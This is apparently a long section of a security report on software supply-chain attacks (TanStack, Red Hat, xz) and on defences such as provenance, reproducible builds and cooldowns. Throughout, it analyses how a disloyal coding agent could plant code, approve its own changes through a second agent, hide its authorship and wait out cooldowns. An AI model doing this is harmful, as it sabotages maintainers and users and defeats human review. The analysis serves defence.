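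The timeline comes from a post-mortem by Tanner Linsley of TanStack, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attacker copied the repository at 17:16 UTC on 10 May and opened the pull request the next morning. The malicious packages appeared in two batches, at 19:20 and 19:26 that evening. The attack took about 26 hours from its first known step, compared with five days for the fastest of the thefts at Axios and LiteLLM. The attacker began with only the permission to propose a change, which everyone has. An agent limited to opening pull requests has the same permission, so that limit protects a project only if its pipeline treats pull requests as untrusted.

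The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both pipeline runs failed and skipped the normal publishing step, yet packages were still published from them. An alert for packages published from a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes, but TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and heard about the attack from outsiders. A researcher with the username carlini posted a full analysis at about 19:50, half an hour after the first packages appeared. (The post-mortem's summary instead credits Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, who had also reported the Axios attack.) Linsley considers the broken tests lucky and thinks a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours.

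TanStack could not remove most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that others depend on. It had to wait for npm's staff to remove them, and the malicious versions stayed available in the meantime.

Half an hour was long enough for the malicious code to reach some users. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran it at 19:21, within about a minute of publication, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company replaced the credentials it believed the code had exposed, but missed one. Someone used that credential to copy all of its repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The malware also spread by itself to more than 170 packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral.

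### Would Level 3 have stopped it?

Several reports described the malicious packages as carrying valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. In a reply on its site, the SLSA project agrees that the attestations were valid but disputes the level. It says npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which means that a hosted service runs the build and users can authenticate the record.

Level 3 adds isolation. A build must not be able to plant files in a store that another build uses, influence the environment of a later build, or access the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. The TanStack attack did all three. According to SLSA, a platform with real Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route.

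Their argument holds up, though they have a standard to defend. The attacker's code could reach the release job only through the shared store, and Level 3 forbids that kind of sharing. But the faulty test job lies outside SLSA's scope, as they concede, and attackers have used the same kind of fault to steal publishing credentials. Level 3 would have blocked the route this attacker took, but perhaps not every route the fault left open.

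Users could not have identified the malicious packages by checking signatures, because the attestations looked just like those on TanStack's legitimate packages. The level is a property of the build platform, so users have to find out separately how well the platform isolates its builds. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared pipeline that it did not write. Users then have to trust whoever controls that pipeline instead of the project's developers.

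GitHub and TanStack have since closed much of this gap. In June 2026 GitHub stopped less trusted jobs from writing to the store they share with other jobs, and changed a default that had let test jobs run outsiders' code too easily. TanStack switched off all its shared stores and removed the setting that had started the test job, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

### An agent that does not have to break in

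Isolation keeps outsiders away from the release job, but it doesn't stop an agent with commit rights from changing the code that the job publishes. If a maintainer's agent pushes harmful code to the main branch and the pipeline publishes it, the attestation will list the correct repository, pipeline and builder at both Level 2 and Level 3. Stronger isolation makes the package more certain to match its source, even when that source is harmful.

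An attack on 9 September 2026 came close to this situation, although it involved a person with a stolen account rather than an agent. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The intruder used a maintainer's account at dforge-mcp, an npm package, for 105 minutes. The intruder could already push to the main branch, and changed the release pipeline to publish without supervision. The malicious version was the newest one available for about 36 minutes. It had valid provenance, which CloudSEK noted shows where an artefact was built but not whether its source was trustworthy. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm that the attack had required.

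The change to the release pipeline was the most noticeable part of that attack, and CloudSEK recommends an alert for such changes. An agent would not need to change the pipeline in a project that already publishes whatever reaches its main branch.

Valid provenance on malware was no longer unusual by then. In August a worm spread through npm, RubyGems and PyPI. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* analyzes a compromised package that had valid npm provenance. If a worm gets into a project that uses trusted publishing and publishes through the project's pipeline, npm attaches provenance automatically.

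### Names in place of identities

Trusted publishing has its own weakness, because registries have identified pipelines and repositories partly by name. On 1 June 2026, someone using a Red Hat maintainer's account published malicious versions of more than 30 packages. Red Hat had protected the main branch, and the protection worked, but npm and PyPI don't check which branch a release comes from. They check only the organization, the repository, the pipeline file's name and, if the project has set one up, a named "environment" with its own rules. The intruder published from temporary side branches, each containing a pipeline file with the expected name. Outsiders can't see Red Hat's settings, so BoostSecurity inferred them from the fact that these releases went through.

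This matters for agents because permission to push to side branches normally only lets them propose changes. In a project set up as Red Hat's apparently was, anyone who can push to a side branch and edit pipeline files can also publish a release. Copilot would still need a person to approve the pipeline run, but the standard permissions of Anthropic's GitHub app are broad enough to publish this way, and a local agent can do whatever its user can. A protected main branch therefore protects less against agents than it seems to, unless the project also opts to restrict publishing to that branch through an environment.

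The flaw that became public in October was in how npm identified trusted publishers. When a maintainer registered a repository as one, npm stored the repository's name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns to it. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and with it the right to publish. The security company Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages.

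According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw affected only registrations that a project had never used to publish, because a successful release ties the registration to the permanent number. The exposed packages averaged several hundred downloads a month, and GitHub already blocks reuse of the names of some busier repositories. Bloom reported the problem on 6 June. Since 2 October, npm has let unused registrations expire after 48 hours. Nobody knows whether an attacker found the flaw first, and GitHub has not said whether it also fixed older registrations.

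An attacker who had found it could have gained release rights to someone else's package by registering a name, without a stolen credential or any relationship with a maintainer. Most of these packages were obscure, though, so the attacker would have been unlikely to reach many machines.

### Who counts as a second reviewer

SLSA addresses harmful source code through its Source Track, which grades how a project handles changes. The track produces a signed record of whether branch protection was on, whether a change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. A user or company can then refuse packages whose source record is inadequate, even if the build record is perfect.

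Such a policy would probably have stopped the Red Hat releases, which came from unprotected branches, and the dforge-mcp release if that project had required review. It would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the source on TanStack's main branch was clean. Level 3 isolation would probably have stopped the TanStack attack but not the other two. A company that wanted to block all three would need records of both protections and a policy that checks them.

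The Source Track's highest level requires two humans to agree to each change, but a repository records only accounts. Suppose an agent on a maintainer's laptop writes a change under her name, and a colleague reads and approves it. The record shows two people, and although the maintainer didn't write the code, her colleague did read it. If the colleague instead has his own agent review the change and approve it from his account, the record looks the same, but perhaps no human has read it.

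An agent with its own visible account is easier to handle, because the standard doesn't count its approval. When such an agent writes a change, projects need GitHub's rule for Copilot, which bars the person who assigned the task from approving the result. Without that rule, the same person could do both, and the record would show two identities even though only one human was involved.

Even an honest second agent may be a weak check. If both agents run on the same model, whatever made one write harmful code could make the other approve it. One attacker can also control both accounts, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

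*Agentic process evidence* suggests filling part of this gap with a new kind of attestation, built from the same components as SLSA's. The ingredient lists that many companies keep for their software may name an AI model, but they don't record the session it was used in, the tools it had, or whether anyone checked the result. A signed record of those facts would help an honest team a great deal, but to be useful against a disloyal agent, it would have to come from a system that the agent cannot write to. The name on a commit is just text. The TanStack attacker put the name "claude" on the malicious commit although Anthropic's model had nothing to do with it, and an agent could as easily leave its own name off.

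npm now offers a more direct way to bring a human back in. With staged publishing, which it introduced in May 2026, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped the Red Hat releases "cold". TanStack's post-mortem had complained about the lack of any such step, because once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code in the right pipeline can publish. An agent that tried to release something on its own initiative would get stuck there too, provided it could not reach the second factor. But staged publishing is optional, and a maintainer who has just asked her agent for a new version will approve the version she is expecting.

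### How many packages carry attestations, and who checks them

Published adoption figures range from 2% to 51%, mostly because researchers count different packages. In 2026, Solarin and colleagues surveyed all of npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry) and found an attestation on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. On PyPI, 40% of the sampled packages had an attestation on at least one release, though that sample leaned toward projects that publish very often.

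Registries contain many packages that nobody maintains anymore, so the higher figures probably better reflect the packages users install. Even by those figures, about half of npm's popular packages lack provenance.

Packages are signed much more often than their signatures are checked. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard behind PyPI's attestations, does not recommend that installers such as pip verify them. PyPI provides an interface for anyone who wants to do so (PyPI, 2024). npm has a command that checks signatures, but the malicious dforge-mcp release would have passed.

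pnpm, an alternative installer for JavaScript packages, has the most ambitious check in use. Since November 2025 it has offered an optional setting that blocks a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that turn it on. That count excludes private projects, but it is still tiny for an ecosystem of npm's size.

He also replayed the rule on 12 attacks in which someone had published with stolen credentials. It caught malicious releases in five of them. These included both malicious Axios versions, because earlier Axios releases had come through a trusted publisher. It missed the March attack on LiteLLM, because LiteLLM had no attestations to lose at the time. He estimated that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 caught releases past the rule by supplying evidence of their own.

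The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It rejected the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 failures came from a single security fix a maintainer published by hand in 2023. More than a third of the repositories that use the setting have added exceptions to it. An exception for a whole package also exempts any malicious version of that package, so false alarms gradually weaken the protection.

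Santos-Grueiro also reports that pnpm's rule caught none of the 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. He had excluded such attacks from the rule's purpose from the start, because they leave no difference in the evidence to compare. This is his most relevant figure for the argument about agents, since a release by a maintainer's agent would belong to the same group.

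### What the records are good for

Trusted publishing and provenance were designed to stop an attacker who has a stolen password or token but no access to the pipeline, and they work well against that attacker. If a package's earlier releases have a provenance record, the attacker's release will lack one. GitHub reports that when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, people investigate whether an attacker made the release. Level 2 provenance also prevents an attacker from passing off a package as the product of someone else's repository.

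The records also help with cleanup. The public log keeps its entries after a registry deletes the package and an intruder deletes the branch. The entry for one of Red Hat's malicious releases still identifies the side branch it came from, which existed for about a second, and the entry for dforge-mcp identifies the intruder's commit. In a 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, two malicious versions came through the project's own pipeline and two more were published with a leftover token. Responders need to distinguish the two because a broken pipeline and a stolen token require different repairs.

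If an agent were disloyal, the same trail would lead quickly to a commit, probably under the maintainer's name. She could then work out that her agent wrote it, and other projects that use the agent would have a reason to search their own histories. But somebody would first have to notice that the package was harmful, and a valid attestation gives them no reason to check it.

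## Rebuilding xz from source: what reproducible builds catch

An attestation comes from the platform that built the package, so anyone who relies on it has to trust that platform. Rebuilding the package elsewhere requires less trust, because if someone else gets an identical file from the same source, the original build machine almost certainly added nothing. A rebuild should have exposed the TanStack attack, because the source on TanStack's main branch was clean and an untouched machine would have produced a different package. The xz backdoor is harder to catch this way, because part of it was in what distributions treated as the source.

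### How a rebuild works

To get an identical file, a rebuilder needs the same source code, build environment and build instructions. Most software doesn't rebuild identically at first, for mundane reasons. In *Reproducible Builds, the first eleven years and beyond!*, Levsen (2024) names timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by the name of the folder where the build ran.

People compare the results by their fingerprints. A program called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file changes the whole string. Suppose a build's entire output is a single word:

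| Who built it | Output | Fingerprint begins |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution | hello | 2cf24dba5fb0 |
| First rebuilder | hello | 2cf24dba5fb0 |
| Second rebuilder | Hello | 185f8db32271 |

A rebuilder whose file matches the distribution's has confirmed the distribution's file. A mismatch could come from a harmless setting or a backdoor, and somebody has to open both files to find out which.

Debian has a service, reproduce.debian.net, that tries to rebuild every package it distributes. According to Debian, the service works from a file in which the original build machine recorded how it built the package. The rebuilder also needs the exact versions of the tools used in the original build. Levsen says that faults in Debian's store of old versions delayed this work for more than five years, until mid-2024.

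Rebuilding from source is best at catching tampering by a build machine, which made it useful right after the xz disclosure. Debian had been building security updates on machines with the backdoored xz installed, and nobody knew whether the backdoor had altered the updates. Vagrant Cascadian, a developer in the Reproducible Builds project, rebuilt a number of them. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported that March that all the ones he tested matched the published files.

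### The archive and the repository

The source code for xz was available both in a public repository and as a release archive, a single compressed file that a maintainer published for each version and that many distributions built from. The build script that activated the backdoor was only in the archives, as Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that disclosed the attack. Jia Tan had added the hidden program itself to the public repository on 23 February 2024, disguised as test files.

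Building from the repository produced a harmless library, as Freund pointed out in a reply about an hour later, but building from the archive on the right kind of system produced the backdoor. Anyone who repeated that build would have got a matching fingerprint, because the backdoor was part of the source they had all agreed on. xz was also unusually reproducible. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the core packages of NixOS, a Linux distribution, from 17 points in its history between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible every time.

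Checking that Debian's copy of the archive matched the one on the project's site wouldn't have caught the backdoor either. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen runs this check on xz 5.8.1, a later, clean version, and the two copies have the same fingerprint. The malicious archives would also have passed, because Jia Tan had published them as the project's official releases.

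Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, along with a great many innocent differences.

### Some 80,000 ordinary lines

Projects add generated files to their archives so that people can build the software without installing the tools that generate those files. Kekäläinen lists the files in the clean 5.8.1 archive that aren't in the repository. The text files in his list total about 82,000 lines, including 26,434 in a single configuration script and 17,392 in the change log.

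The attacker changed fewer than 30 lines of one standard script, judging by Malka's printed comparison with the ordinary version. The script had a familiar name, and archives normally include files of its kind, so its presence wasn't suspicious. Kekäläinen concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the problem. Reading the script closely would probably not have helped, because such scripts are very hard to read and full of commands that would look alarming anywhere else. He found one small clue, a version number in the file's header that was much too high, but noticing it would have required long experience with these tools.

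A computer can find every difference between an archive and its repository in seconds, but a rule against any difference would reject a lot of legitimate software. Malka describes a proposal for such a check in NixOS and thinks it wouldn't work in practice. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers the extra files in an archive a feature.

Maintainers can also reduce the problem. The PostgreSQL database project has made its archives reproducible, so anyone can regenerate one from the repository and compare the two. Simon Josefsson has done the same for five projects he releases, including Libidn2 and GNU SASL. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), he describes trying to reproduce the xz 5.8.1 archive too, but he first had to imitate the xz maintainers' build environment. Another of his projects, libntlm, now publishes archives with no generated files.

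Distributions can also stop using the archives. Reproducible Builds (2024) quoted the developer kpcyrd, who argued that a distribution claiming to build from source should use snapshots of the repository. Many packages already did, and the project expected the xz attack to speed up the change. Arch Linux had switched its xz package to the repository on 28 March 2024, the day before the public disclosure, and the operating system Haiku followed two days later, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

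### Building it both ways

Malka's own proposal avoids the 80,000 lines by building xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the finished libraries. If the extra files are harmless, they should not change the result.

xz is among the first packages that NixOS builds, because it unpacks the source of many others. This first build has to use the release archive, because the repository lacks some of the scripts and the tools that generate them depend on xz. Once those tools exist, NixOS could build xz again from the repository as a check.

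When Malka tried this on the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical, because the backdoor activated only in builds for the distributions it targeted, and NixOS wasn't one of them. When he imitated the conditions of a targeted distribution, the libraries differed in size, at 258 and 210 kilobytes. He admits that his title, which says that NixOS could have detected the backdoor, is "a little bit catchy".

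In the first hours after the disclosure, Patrakov (2024) compared Arch's supposedly infected xz package with its replacement. The machine code was identical, and he correctly concluded that neither package contained the backdoor. This was good news for Arch and NixOS users, but it means that a distribution the attacker isn't targeting can run the comparison perfectly and never warn the distributions at risk.

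If Debian or Fedora, which were targets, had built xz once from the release tarball and again from the git repository, they should have seen a difference between the two builds. They could have done this within days of the release on 24 February, about a month before Freund found the backdoor. Of the checks proposed after xz, this seems the most useful against this attack. It works only if the package builds reproducibly and the first build can't corrupt the second. A tampered xz could in theory corrupt the second build, though Malka thinks such an attack would be extremely complex.

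Volunteers also searched other packages for similar backdoors. *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort* (Leininger, 2024) reports that they had found no "smoking gun" by late April 2024.

### Rates and rules since xz

Published reproducibility rates differ enormously between collections of software, partly because they measure different things.

| Software | What was compared | Identical |
|---|---|---|
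| Debian 14 ("forky"), June 2026 | Test builds of each package | 95.4% |
| NixOS minimal installation image, 2024 | Components of the image | 99.87% |
| F-Droid Android apps, 2026 | Rebuilds of versions that had matched when published | About 78% |
| Popular PyPI releases, 2026 | Rebuilds by Google's OSS Rebuild | 19.1% |

The share of Debian packages that build reproducibly has changed little in years. Levsen's figures range from 93.2% for the stretch release to 96.9% for bookworm, and Reproducible Builds still counted 1,256 packages in forky that failed to reproduce. A few of the failures matter a lot. In 2024 they included grub2, which starts many Linux machines, and 21 others among the 1,337 most popular packages.

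Enforcement has changed more than the reproducibility rate. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages from "testing", the collection that becomes its next stable release, if they can't be reproduced. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, called this "a small step in code, but a giant leap in commitment". Gevers explained in a follow-up that packagers can ask for exceptions. He also said the rule relies on rebuilds of the files Debian ships, while the 95.4% comes from test builds that serve as a stress test.

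The backdoored xz would probably have satisfied this rule, since xz was reproducible and the backdoor was in the archive. Another new Debian service, debaudit, checks the source packages themselves. Its creator, Lucas Nussbaum, announced it in March 2026, according to a Debian news item that Giraud submitted. It checks whether Debian's copy of an archive is the one the project published, and whether the packaging repository matches what the packager uploaded. Nussbaum (2026) counted 22,016 packages, or 57%, whose archive was identical to the project's, a test the malicious xz archive would also have passed.

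Direct uploads from a repository are still rare in Debian. Nussbaum found that 801 packages, about 2% of the total, were uploaded with tag2upload, a tool for this purpose. These uploads can also be surprisingly hard to trace. Among new versions uploaded this way, 191 could be compared with the commit recorded in the project's own archive, and only 48 matched. For conventional uploads, 4,380 of 4,635 matched. Repackaging explains some of the mismatches, and Nussbaum thinks both methods work well if packagers follow good practice.

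Package registries are much further behind. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes *No Snake Oil*, a study of 12,180 popular PyPI releases and two tools that rebuild packages in bulk, OSS Rebuild and Macaron. OSS Rebuild's output was identical to the published package in 19.1% of cases, and Macaron's in 15.4%. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, it accepted 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's results and 60.2% of Macaron's. That makes rebuilding practical for far more packages, but users then have to trust that the differences the program ignores are harmless.

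A rebuilder also has to find the right source. *VCAligner* examined 2,984 popular PyPI packages and found that version labels failed to identify the right commit for about 15% of them. Older software can also stop building. Of 18,904 Android app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible, researchers could still build 83%. The others failed mainly because tools or libraries had disappeared. Of the versions that did build, 94% were still reproducible.

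Even so, rebuilding could have caught some of the 2026 attacks. The malicious versions of Axios and the March versions of LiteLLM had no counterpart in the projects' source, so a rebuild should have differed from both. But npm and PyPI make a package available before anyone has rebuilt it, and both attacks were over within three hours, so the result would have had to arrive quickly.

### A change that every rebuild confirms

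A coding agent with commit rights can put its entire change in the public repository. The release archive then matches the repository, so building from either gives the same library, and everyone who rebuilds it gets the same fingerprint. Levsen says of reproducible builds in general that insecure software remains insecure when people build it reproducibly.

The move away from archives also changes which rights an attacker needs. The xz attack required release rights because somebody had to publish an archive that differed from the repository. An agent that can push to the main branch but can't publish releases could not have done this, but it wouldn't need to, because an honest maintainer would include its change in the next release. Reproducible builds and repository snapshots stop attackers from secretly changing code between the repository and the user, so whether such an attack works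 depends on review of the source.

xz gives mixed evidence about how hard it is to get past that review. The hidden program was in the public repository for 34 days before Freund reported the backdoor to Debian. Kekäläinen notes that Jia Tan added it without a pull request, and that the new test files came without any tests that used them. That was odd, but sloppy commits are common, and he thinks only another xz developer could have recognized it as suspicious. The only other maintainer was Lasse Collin.

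A smaller act of sabotage didn't depend on the release archive. On 28 February, Jia Tan added a subtle typo that caused xz to be built without Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. Cox isn't sure what it was for. Collin is listed as the committer, so he may have looked at the change and missed the error. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the repository would have reproduced the flaw.

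Jia Tan kept the activating script out of the repository, even though nobody who built from it would get the backdoor. He presumably thought people might read the repository, as Collin did. A commit also stays on public record with a name and date, so a reader or automated scanner can find it years later, whereas hardly anyone opened the release archives.

The attacker's remaining effort depends mostly on whether a second person reads the changes. If nobody does, committing harmful code in the open takes a maintainer's agent almost no extra effort. If a knowledgeable colleague reads every change, the code has to pass as routine work or an honest mistake. That takes more skill and limits what the code can do, since a large hidden program is difficult to explain in a date library. Nobody has measured the extra work in hours. The risk probably matters more than the labor, because one rejected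 change could lead people to examine everything else the agent has written.

Reading code takes defenders a lot of time as well. Jia Tan made about 500 commits to xz. At 15 minutes per commit, a reviewer would have needed 125 hours to check one contributor's work on one small library. The 15 minutes is a guess, too long for a spelling fix and too short for compression code. Language models could reduce that time. Kekäläinen suggests giving a model the full list of differences between two releases and asking which ones might have introduced a backdoor, though he offers this as a tip for packagers, not a tested defense.

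## The backdoored xz in Linux distributions: vetting and delay before installation

Distributions protect their users from a bad release in two ways. They vet the release, examining it before they accept it, and they delay it, so that other people can run it first and find its problems before most users install it. Either could have stopped the backdoored xz in the 33 days between its release on 24 February 2024 and its discovery on 28 March.

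### From release to discovery

A distribution keeps its software in several collections. Debian puts a new version into "unstable" first and moves it automatically to "testing" after 2 to 10 days. "Stable", the collection for ordinary use, changes only through a separate release process, as Nesbitt explains in *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Fedora's newest collection is called Rawhide, and each numbered version of Fedora has a beta before its final release.

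Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* gives these dates:

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Jia Tan releases xz 5.6.0 |
| 26 February | 2 | Debian unstable takes 5.6.0 |
| 27 February | 3 | Jia Tan starts emailing Fedora's packager |
| 4 March | 9 | Red Hat's distributions start seeing memory errors |
| 5 March | 10 | Debian testing takes 5.6.0 |
| 9 March | 14 | Jia Tan releases 5.6.1 with a repaired backdoor |
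| 27 March | 32 | Debian takes 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | 33 | Andres Freund tells Debian about the backdoor, and Debian reverts to an older version |

Jia Tan lobbied for both versions. Richard Jones, a Red Hat engineer who handled the xz update for Fedora, wrote on a Fedora mailing list that Jia Tan had been "very insistent" in his emails. That hadn't seemed suspicious; Jones later wrote there that he had sent similar requests about his own projects, and that packagers normally welcome a keen maintainer. On 25 March the Hans Jansen account, which had contributed the 2023 speed improvement, asked Debian to take 5.6.1, and messages from other addresses with no history elsewhere supported the request. Debian's packager made the update two days later. Debian's changelog shows that the security team reversed it 17 hours after that.

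### What packagers check

Packagers mostly want to know whether a new version builds, passes its tests, and works with everything that depends on it. Two requests to Ubuntu, which takes many of its packages from Debian, illustrate the information they use. The first, Launchpad's *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*, says that 5.6.0 unpacked files 60% faster in the requester's own tests on ordinary PC processors. It also mentions that Debian's packager had made a few fixes so that xz would work with other software.

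Jia Tan wrote the second request on the day Freund contacted Debian. In *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, posted on Launchpad, he introduces himself as a maintainer of the project and presents 5.6.1 as a bug-fix release. He lists corrections to translated manual pages and explains why the other fixes wouldn't affect Ubuntu. A packager would normally welcome such a list, since few people outside a project can explain its changes as well as a maintainer can.

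Packagers also check that a release comes from the project, and the backdoored xz release did. They do not usually read all the code. Nesbitt thinks that distribution reviewers tend to notice crude malware, such as a disguised script that downloads a program during installation. That is plausible, and much of the malware in the recent registry attacks was of this kind. But Jones considers it very unlikely that Fedora would have found the xz backdoor "even if we'd spent days inspecting the tarball" (the release archive). Jones had accepted the release, and so had some motive to think that nobody could have caught it, but the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen reached much the same conclusion.

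### The warning signs

Testing came closer to exposing the backdoor than reading did. Users of the Gentoo distribution reported the first problem, crashes, on release day. Cox thinks an unintentional bug in Jansen's speed improvement caused them, because Gentoo does not modify its remote-login program in the way the backdoor required.

The backdoor did cause the memory errors of 4 March. Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program for mistakes in its use of memory, reported them. Jones saw the failure in his own projects too, and Fedora notified Jia Tan. This was normal, since a project's maintainer is usually the best person to explain an error in its code. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, which Cox calls a misdirection, and repaired the backdoor itself the next day.

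According to Jones, Fedora had meanwhile responded to the Valgrind problem by switching off the feature behind Jansen's speed improvement. Jones believes the backdoor could not run without that feature, so Fedora had disabled it without knowing it was there. Fedora 40 was also about to enter its beta freeze, when few updates are allowed. Jones says the freeze "meant we got lucky" with Fedora 40, though less so with Fedora 41, which was still at an early stage. Red Hat nevertheless announced on 29 March that both Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta had shipped backdoored versions of xz.

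Automated testing revealed a symptom of the attack within nine days, but the safeguard failed because the report went to the attacker, who by then was the person people asked about xz. A coding agent might reach that position much faster. A maintainer who receives a Valgrind report today may well hand it to her agent. If the agent had planted the fault, it would be repairing its own malware and drafting the explanation she sends back.

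### How Freund found it

Freund works on the database PostgreSQL. In a comment quoted in the discussion under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he says he noticed the problem while reducing background activity on his computer so he could time small pieces of code. He saw that sshd, the remote-login program, was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though login attempts were failing immediately because of wrong usernames. He traced the time to xz's library, then remembered an odd Valgrind complaint in his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

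Freund noticed a delay of about half a second. He measured 0.8 seconds for a failed login with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but he later realized the problem came from xz itself. He also said he was not a security researcher.

### Which defense worked

Vetting failed. Packagers at Debian and Fedora accepted the release, and the errors that turned up in testing led to a better backdoor.

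Delay protected people on stable versions, who never received the backdoored xz. Freund, who discovered the backdoor, was running Debian unstable, so he was one of the early users this defense depends on. But the shorter delay between unstable and testing didn't stop the backdoored version. It moved to testing eight days after Debian first took it, well within the usual range, because nobody had noticed a problem that would have held it back. Only the much longer wait before a stable release was enough, and in some distributions that wait was nearly over. Fedora 40 came out on 23 April and Ubuntu 24.04 on 25 April, both within a month of Freund's discovery.

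Any one user was extremely unlikely to notice the xz backdoor, but a distribution with many early users has better odds that someone will. Suppose that 10,000 people run a new version early, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the problem within a month. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. With 5,000 early users it is about 39%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for xz, but they illustrate how a discovery that is lucky for the person who makes it can still be fairly likely when thousands of people install a version first. A backdoor that didn't slow down logins would have reduced everyone's chances, perhaps to almost nothing.

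Delay could also protect distributions because systemd was dropping the dependence on xz that the backdoor needed. A developer proposed the change on 29 February, as part of a general effort to slim systemd down, and the project merged it on 5 March. Cox thinks this would have defeated the attack, so any distribution that held back the backdoored xz until it shipped the new systemd would have been protected even if nobody had ever found the backdoor.

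### A seven-day cooldown on four releases

Tools that install packages from registries have recently begun to copy this delay with cooldown rules. The table shows how a seven-day rule would have applied to four malicious releases. The xz entry is for a hypothetical distribution that waited a week before taking the new version.

| Release | Time before discovery or removal | Result of a seven-day cooldown |
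|---|---|---|
| Package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI | 18 minutes to about an hour | Kept out |
| TanStack | About 30 minutes to a public analysis | Kept out, if npm removes it within the week |
| Axios | 2 h 54 min to removal | Kept out |
| xz 5.6.0 | 33 days | Accepted on 2 March, 26 days before discovery |

A one-day cooldown would probably have been enough for the first three. Stopping xz would have required a cooldown of more than a month, which would also delay every ordinary bug fix. The condition for TanStack applies to any cooldown, because a version identified as malicious but not removed becomes installable when the wait ends.

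Larger samples show a similar pattern. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The security engineer William Woodruff reviewed ten attacks, including xz, and found that eight had a window of less than a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes his estimate that waiting would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

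These figures are good evidence about releases published with stolen credentials, the only kind in Santos-Grueiro's sample, but much weaker evidence about a disloyal maintainer or agent. All three reviews also cover only attacks that somebody discovered, so they omit any backdoor that has gone unnoticed for two years, which would have the longest window of all. GitHub itself says that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer, or a compromised build system.

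If an agent with release rights published code that stole passwords on installation, a three-day cooldown would probably protect most people who used one. But the agent could instead plant a flaw that did nothing visible and wait for the three days to pass. Cooldowns therefore raise the skill an attack requires, because the code has to go undetected while scanners and early users have access to it. They do little to hinder an agent that can already write such code.

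### Cooldowns in package managers

Nesbitt counts five JavaScript tools that added a cooldown setting within six months, from pnpm and Yarn in September 2025 to npm in February 2026. The main Python installers followed. The cooldowns vary widely in length, and only some are on by default.

| Tool | Waiting time | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days | By default, except for security updates |
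| Renovate, another update service | 3 days for npm packages | In its recommended configuration |
| pnpm, version 11 and later | 1 day | By default, but with an exception |
| npm, Yarn, Bun, pip, uv, Poetry and Bundler | The user chooses | When the user sets it |
| Snyk, a security service | 21 days | Always, for its automatic upgrade proposals |
| Cargo, for Rust | The user chooses | Only in test versions, as of August 2026 |

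pnpm makes an exception and installs a version younger than the waiting time if no older one meets the request. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm enforces the waiting time strictly once a user sets it explicitly, so a project that relies on the default has weaker protection than one that writes the same number into its settings.

Defaults matter because few projects choose a cooldown on their own. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By 30 April 2026, ten months after the cooldown setting became available, 135 (9%) had adopted it. Most chose seven days. Of the 75 adoptions with purely security-related motives, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. None of the 135 projects dropped cooldowns entirely.

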